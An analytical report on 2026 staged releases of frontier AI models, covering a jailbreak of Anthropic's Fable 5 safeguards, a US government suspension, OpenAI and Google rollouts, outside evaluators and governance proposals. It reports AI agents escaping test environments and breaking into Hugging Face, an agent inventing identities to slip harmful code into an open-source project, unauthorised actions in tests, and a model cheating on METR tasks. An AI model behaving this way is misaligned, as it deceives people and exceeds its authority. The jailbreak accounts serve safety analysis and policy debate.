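Anthropic was already testing something very close to those safeguards when it made the first statement. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of June, reports that Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The public bounty had received its 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its attack to the launch version, which suggests that this version existed by about 4 June. So Anthropic probably meant that the safeguards were unfinished, or that it had not yet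 judged them good enough. Its published test results don't explain why it changed its mind during the week.

Anthropic did relax one requirement. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. At launch it admitted that they were less precise than it wanted, because it had put safety and speed first. A developer can make a filter stronger by having it block more, so accepting more false alarms could solve the problem within days. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

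That decision involved a moral judgment that security engineers and biologists should lose some legitimate use of the model so that everyone else could have the rest of it sooner. Anthropic was open about this trade-off, which was probably a good one, since those users could still use Opus 4.8 or apply for vetted access. But any claim that the safeguards were ready depended partly on accepting the trade-off.

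The closest thing to a pass mark was Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had tested them for a few hours and then for about two more days. Another week of testing would have produced either better evidence or a jailbreak for Anthropic to fix. Anthropic wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, and a week's delay has disadvantages, but the company published no estimate of them.

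### The suspension

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

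The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release but was unsuccessful (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The privacy association IAPP cites Politico's report of tense calls between the two sides, after which a senior official described the controls as "a last resort". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a harsher version of the administration's complaint.

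Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that the decision had no interagency review. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that none was required.

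Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the reported jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to such narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it done through a transparent process set out in law.

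After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If those results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new.

They do not fully answer the government, though. One narrow jailbreak may mean that a more serious one is close, and officials learned of this one within three days of the launch, while AISI was still extending its own attack. Pausing for a few days to check would have been reasonable. If the official's account is correct, Anthropic's refusal left the government with a much cruder measure. That measure also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, even though Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was supposed to be the version without them.

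### What restored access

The government let Mythos 5 return first. On 26 June it approved access for some American organisations, over 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts routine programming more often. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to argue that only the second version was strong enough for public release.

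Anthropic's promises may have mattered more than the classifier. In a letter reported by The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and technical staff to help them run tests.

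Lutnick publicly attributed the withdrawal of the controls to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. He also said one of his aims was to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

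The episode therefore changed the criteria for access as well as the safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic had selected partners in more than 15 countries by how many people an attack on their software would harm. On 26 June an organisation also had to be American to get access. A foreign company that maintains hospital ventilator software was still as important as it had been three weeks earlier, and nobody had found new evidence that it would misuse the model. The government may have had good reasons to put American defenders first, but those reasons concern whose safety counts for more, and testing the model could not confirm them.

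### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could do with existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
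- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return combines the scores into five levels, from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would be a level 0 finding.

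Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

This is sensible for comparing two jailbreaks found in the same week, but if developers use it to set policy over several years, every powerful model one company releases lowers the score of the next company's jailbreaks. The draft also does not specify what score should lead a developer to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately. That promise would be more useful if it also included how long those countermeasures may fail before the public loses access.

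The same document comes closer to stating a moral standard than anything else in the four releases. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. It prohibits uses such as writing ransomware mainly because they help attackers far more than defenders. Testing a company's defences by breaking in is high-risk. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic intends to block it on Fable 5 until it can better identify who is asking and who authorised the test.

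This standard compares attackers' gains with defenders'. It does not address which defenders should get the unrestricted model first, or how much risk is acceptable for people who never use it. The equal-access and consent views in the earlier example raise those questions.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

After July, Anthropic mostly made the safeguards less intrusive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced rerouting of biology questions by about 85% in its tests, so that more people could ask about lab results or symptoms.

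By early September Anthropic had released version 5.1 of both models. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, according to the model's system card. It also introduced a system that let business customers avoid data retention entirely (ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*), after requiring 30 days' retention in June.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that only selected American organisations could use it. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source program and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code. AISI ran the tests with internet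 access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, so the conditions differed from customer use.

In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real work. But AISI, which had found a problem in real systems and was well placed to look for it again, could not do so before the next release.

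Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions on 9 November. Everyone can use Fable 5.2. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, which Anthropic recently expanded.

Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). This drop could mean that the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests, or that they let more harmful ones through. Suppose they used to block 100 requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, and now block 45. It matters a great deal whether those 45 still include all 10 dangerous ones.

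### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 Sol broadly and showed the US government its plans in advance. The government asked it to start with a limited release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a "small group of trusted partners" (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026) and told the government who they were. OpenAI did not publish their number or names.

The model had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cautioned that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a further reason for a phased release.

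OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one older AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand. This is an impressive amount of testing, but outsiders can't judge how much safer it made the model without knowing how many jailbreaks the search found, how serious they were and how many OpenAI fixed.

The preview had a clearer purpose than many limited releases. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Trusted partners could answer the second question quite well but, like most vetted users, were poorly placed to answer the first. OpenAI did not announce what result would have led it to extend the preview.

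General access began on 9 July, after 13 days (Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026)). The technology site Noqta reports that CAISI ran further tests during the preview, including tests on cybersecurity, biology and destructive actions. OpenAI had cooperated reluctantly, arguing that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

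Sol was one of the two models in the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing of its release looks worse in retrospect, because OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings when Sol became generally available on 9 July, and the break-in began two days later. The incident does not show that the public version was unsafe, because some safeguards were off and the other model carried out most of the break-in. But a rule that staff must explain every known breach before access expands, as in the first row of the proposed schedule, would have delayed the release and drawn attention to the warnings.

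### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, although it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its initial release was broader than that of Sol, which had a lower rating but went only to selected partners at first. For Astra, OpenAI staged access to the advanced cybersecurity functions and relied on safeguards for the rest.

Some of those safeguards applied before any customer had the model. OpenAI isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its full working sessions, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. These measures address the kind of failure that occurred in July. They are also a better example of a first-stage condition than anything OpenAI described for Sol, although the company did not disclose the evaluation's passing score.

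Other safeguards apply to customers. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, at considerable cost, and can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

Whether this was enough depends on how far safer behaviour offsets greater capability. If Astra were half as likely as Sol to do something harmful but could do four times as much damage, the expected harm would double. OpenAI reported the improvements in behaviour in some detail, but did not weigh them against the increase in capability to estimate whether overall risk had risen or fallen.

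### Gemini 4 Argon

Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was giving Argon first to a select group of defenders through its Fairwind Program. These users and Google's own teams would get a version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* adds that wider access would start with companies that pay for API access and with Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google gave no date for this wider access.

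It said that internal and external teams had attacked the public safeguards, that it was still adjusting them in response to early testers' feedback, and that monitors could stop the model when necessary. It was also taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. This account explains each step reasonably well but doesn't specify the conditions for moving to the next one.

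Google's evidence of benefit included Argon's discovery of a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals around the world. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Withholding the name is sensible while the flaw is unpatched, but Google could still have reported whether a patch existed, since finding a flaw protects patients only once someone fixes it.

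Starting the wider release with paying customers needs more justification than starting with defenders. Payment details make users easier to trace, but they don't show that a user is honest. Also, a volunteer who maintains free software may have as good a use for the model as a large company.

### Conditions met, unmet and undisclosed

None of the three companies explained how it weighed the moral standards that conflict in such a release. Anthropic compared attackers' gains with defenders' gains, but only after Fable 5 had returned. OpenAI said it believed in broad access but did not say how much added danger to outsiders would outweigh it. In the table, "undisclosed" means the announcements and reports discussed here do not give the answer, though the company may have one internally.

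| Condition | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users first | Met: 63 days | Met: 13 days | Planned for advanced cyber functions | Met |
| General access | 9 June, restored 1 July | 9 July | 3 September | No date at launch |
| Measurable pass mark for expansion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Outsiders attacked the safeguards | Met | Met | Met | Met, according to Google |
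| Those attacks finished before general access | Unmet: AISI was still testing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Level of harm that would end access | Undisclosed; draft severity scale came later | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Moral standards stated | Partly, after release | Only a general belief in broad access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

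## Who decides whether to expand

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, but also earns money from releasing it. Even honest staff may judge the effects too favourably when their company's revenue depends on their conclusion. Engineers' ability to estimate how long a jailbreak takes to find also gives them no special authority over contested questions, such as whether a credit union should wait for access so that patients are safer.

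Most releases involve doubt about both the effects and the standards for judging them. If only the effects were in doubt, the decision could go to whoever predicts them best, but doubt about the standards makes it more important that the people affected have a fair say. Each of the four main arrangements handles one kind of doubt better than the other.

| Who decides | What it knows | What biases it | Speed | How others can challenge it |
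|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Its own tests, its users, the model's internals | Revenue and fear of rivals | Hours | Complaints to the board; lawsuits, usually after harm |
| A government | Secret intelligence about attackers; what developers share | National advantage, political quarrels | Hours to stop a model, weeks to restore it | Courts and legislatures, if the law lets them |
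| Independent evaluators | What their access reveals; experience of other companies | Dependence on developers for access | Weeks or months | Other evaluators, if the methods are public |
| Public deliberation | What people at risk object to | Whoever words the question and picks the witnesses | Months | A later vote or assembly |

### The developer alone

Toh and Jain describe self-assessment by developers as fast but not independently verified. The speed helps when someone publishes a jailbreak, because the developer can withdraw a function the same afternoon. But outsiders have few ways to contest a launch before it happens.

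Lawsuits can hold developers responsible after a release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at a company that puts growth before safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, also counts existing product-liability law among the ways to hold developers responsible (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to prevent harm that a court can trace to them, but it probably does little for a credit union whose only complaint is that a large bank got the model first.

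Employees can object earlier, at some risk to their jobs. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

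### Government approval in the United States

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before both vetted and general access.

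The arrangement is voluntary. The order rules out any mandatory licence and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to denying a class of users an entire service. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and restoring Fable 5 took 19 days. Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms privately, so the next company has little idea what officials will expect of it.

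Critics on the left and right think this amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, even though no single step created a licence. A developer that has seen a rival suddenly lose its best product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", and adds that the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence and reported no expert-led evaluation.

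The administration can point to the order's wording, and an article in Just Security notes that a mandatory licence would need authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke. The order therefore doesn't create a mandatory licence in law, but the critics seem right about its effect in June, when refusing a voluntary request could lead to a compulsory measure under another law.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

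Both opponents and supporters of regulation worry about the secrecy, because an ordinary licence comes with published criteria, written reasons and an appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order already provides a basis for workable regulation and that its main fault is that it is voluntary. A law could adopt both proposals by requiring developers to submit their models and officials to explain their decisions.

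Governments may know things that developers don't, such as which hospitals a hostile state is planning to attack. But they may lack people who understand the models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had not hired the experts they needed and were running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Political disputes can also affect governments' decisions. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to litigation, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the same company's models. When the government then restricted those models, outsiders could not easily tell how much of the decision was about security.

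### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

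The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees review compliance by then.

These audits should help with scientific uncertainty because they test whether controls work as intended, but they don't address who should get a model. If a company refused access to every small bank, an auditor could still truthfully report that all its monitors work. Kupor said in October that officials were considering how they could verify companies' claims themselves, perhaps with auditors reporting to boards and the government keeping the power to enforce.

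### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies can contest the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which gives them a clearer route of appeal than Anthropic had in June.

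The EU's code of practice for these models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these standards correspond to their three levels of access, but the code does not specify what any of the standards requires.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a developer's own tests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, perhaps this month, because both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing.

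An exemption makes sense for experiments that affect only the laboratory, because requiring a regulator to approve each one would slow safety research too. But the break-in harmed Hugging Face just as much whether or not OpenAI meant to sell the prototype. The exemption may also be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in that test, because customers were already using it. If the exemption does cover such tests, the Commission will have strong powers over general access but very little power over internal use, where the most serious known incident began.

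### Independent evaluators

Evaluators can learn nearly as much as a developer's own staff if the developer lets them. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

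OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. The table compares some of the two companies' terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
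| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

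Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The most important objection for release decisions may be thezvi's, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to this by examining how test results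 inform releases.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply the access and computing credits. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days at OpenAI, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's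 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Evaluators sometimes criticize the developers they depend on. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions.

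The same evaluation shows how much doubt can remain after a competent test. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

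Evaluators also work more slowly than the companies they study. Apollo's assessment will take four months, while OpenAI made Sol and its successor generally available eight weeks apart. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a release, and expertise in testing doesn't give evaluators any more right than developers to decide how much a patient's consent should count. Evaluators are best placed to report whether a model meets a condition for expansion that someone else has set.

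### Public deliberation

On 4 October Trump announced a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and deliver a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. This lets more people give their views, but officials can ignore them.

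A citizens' assembly would give the public more influence. For example, a hundred people chosen by lot could spend several weekends hearing from engineers, hospital patients, large banks and credit unions. The members could then decide whether large banks may have a flaw-finding model six months before credit unions, and what the banks would owe the credit unions in return. They would not be able to judge technical questions such as whether a classifier will resist a skilled attacker.

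The organisers of an assembly could sway its result through the wording of the question. "Should hospitals go without a tool that finds flaws?" and "Should patients bear a risk they never accepted?" may get different answers about the same model. Letting opposing groups choose some of the witnesses would limit this influence. An assembly in one country would still leave out people abroad whom the model could harm.

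An assembly is too slow to consider every release, but moral standards usually change more slowly than models, so the assembly could meet once a year to set general terms, such as a three-month limit on any head start that excludes small organisations. Evaluators would report whether a particular model meets the terms, and the developer would choose when to release it within those terms. A government that knew of an urgent threat could stop a release for two weeks, or longer with a judge's approval.

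The terms would have to be specific. If the assembly asked only for "no serious risk to patients", evaluators who found that two of ten novices could break into a test hospital would have to decide for themselves whether that was serious. Methods for weighing moral views could help the assembly see what its choices imply, but the assembly would first have to decide how much credence to give each view.

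### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access gives defenders a head start, and it also gives the chosen organisations a better tool than their competitors have. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos Preview is some evidence of the security gain, but the same result could help a participating software company win customers from one that was left out.

OpenAI objected when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and Altman complained of the government "picking the customers". The company shared the names of proposed customers with officials, who gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

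OpenAI is right that officials can favour their friends, but a developer that selects its own partners may also favour companies that buy its other products. A rejected applicant can no more appeal against OpenAI's decision than against the government's. The objection is to secret selection, whether by a government or a developer. A developer could publish its criteria, give rejected applicants a reason and let an outside panel review complaints. If 300 organisations qualified for 100 places, it could draw lots among those whose software protects about the same number of people.

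The June order does address part of the problem by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. That help would meet much of the credit union's complaint if it came in time, but it would not help a similar bank in Brazil.

Countries face the same dispute. Restricting a model to American organisations may keep it from a hostile intelligence service, but it also leaves hospitals in allied countries exposed to flaws that attackers find by other means. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. That would also reduce the restriction's security benefit, because foreign customers would move to models that American companies can't monitor.

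Toh and Jain propose taking these decisions away from developers. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could use models for exploration, subject to checks on identity and use that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use the most capable models, and the host would log everything they did.

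A regulator would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these factors indicated. A model with modest capabilities that could act on its own for days inside a power company's network would therefore be in the top tier. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers and that an international body publish common criteria.

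Shared criteria would make it harder to favour particular firms. But the proposal is stricter than current practice, because ordinary customers now use frontier models with safeguards. Applied literally, it would take Claude Fable 5.2 away from them, unless the regulator treated the safeguarded version as a less capable system. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad middle tier will limit the damage. Whether that is enough depends on how far the middle tier lags, since a small firm might tolerate being two months behind a large competitor but not three years.

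### Competition and promises to pause

Competition makes it harder for any decision-maker to wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Critics doubt that a company can credibly warn about a race while competing in it. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. The organisers also cited the February change.

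Some of the distrust is older. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without doing everything it promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. A company may have good reasons to revise a promise, but outsiders have little protection if it can do so just before a launch. Anthropic and others could agree to give six months' public notice before weakening any promise.

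Whether a pause can work depends partly on what each developer expects the others to do. Suppose two developers each value a joint pause at 10 points, a joint race at 4, and pausing alone at 0 because the rival would take all the customers. If each values racing alone at 7, it would rather pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so evaluators who could confirm that both had stopped might be enough to sustain the pause. If each values racing alone at 12, it does better by racing whatever the other does. A joint pause would then hold only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 2 points, which a government would probably have to impose.

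Anthropic has a strong argument against a long pause by one company in either case, but a weaker one against delaying a particular model until its safeguards work. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in this way despite having the same rivals. Anthropic's old commitment covered both long pauses and such delays. A narrower commitment could have kept only the delays, by requiring Anthropic to hold any model that failed a named test and to resume only when an outside evaluator confirmed the repair.

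Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to advance its models more slowly, and presented embedded evaluators as the first step. Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because there is "no magical kill switch" that would make America's adversaries stop too. But evaluators could at least check whether companies that agreed to slow down had done so. Without such checks, each company has to guess whether the others had slowed down. An agreement among American companies would still not bind a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so the companies would need to decide in advance how much of their lead they were willing to lose before they resumed.
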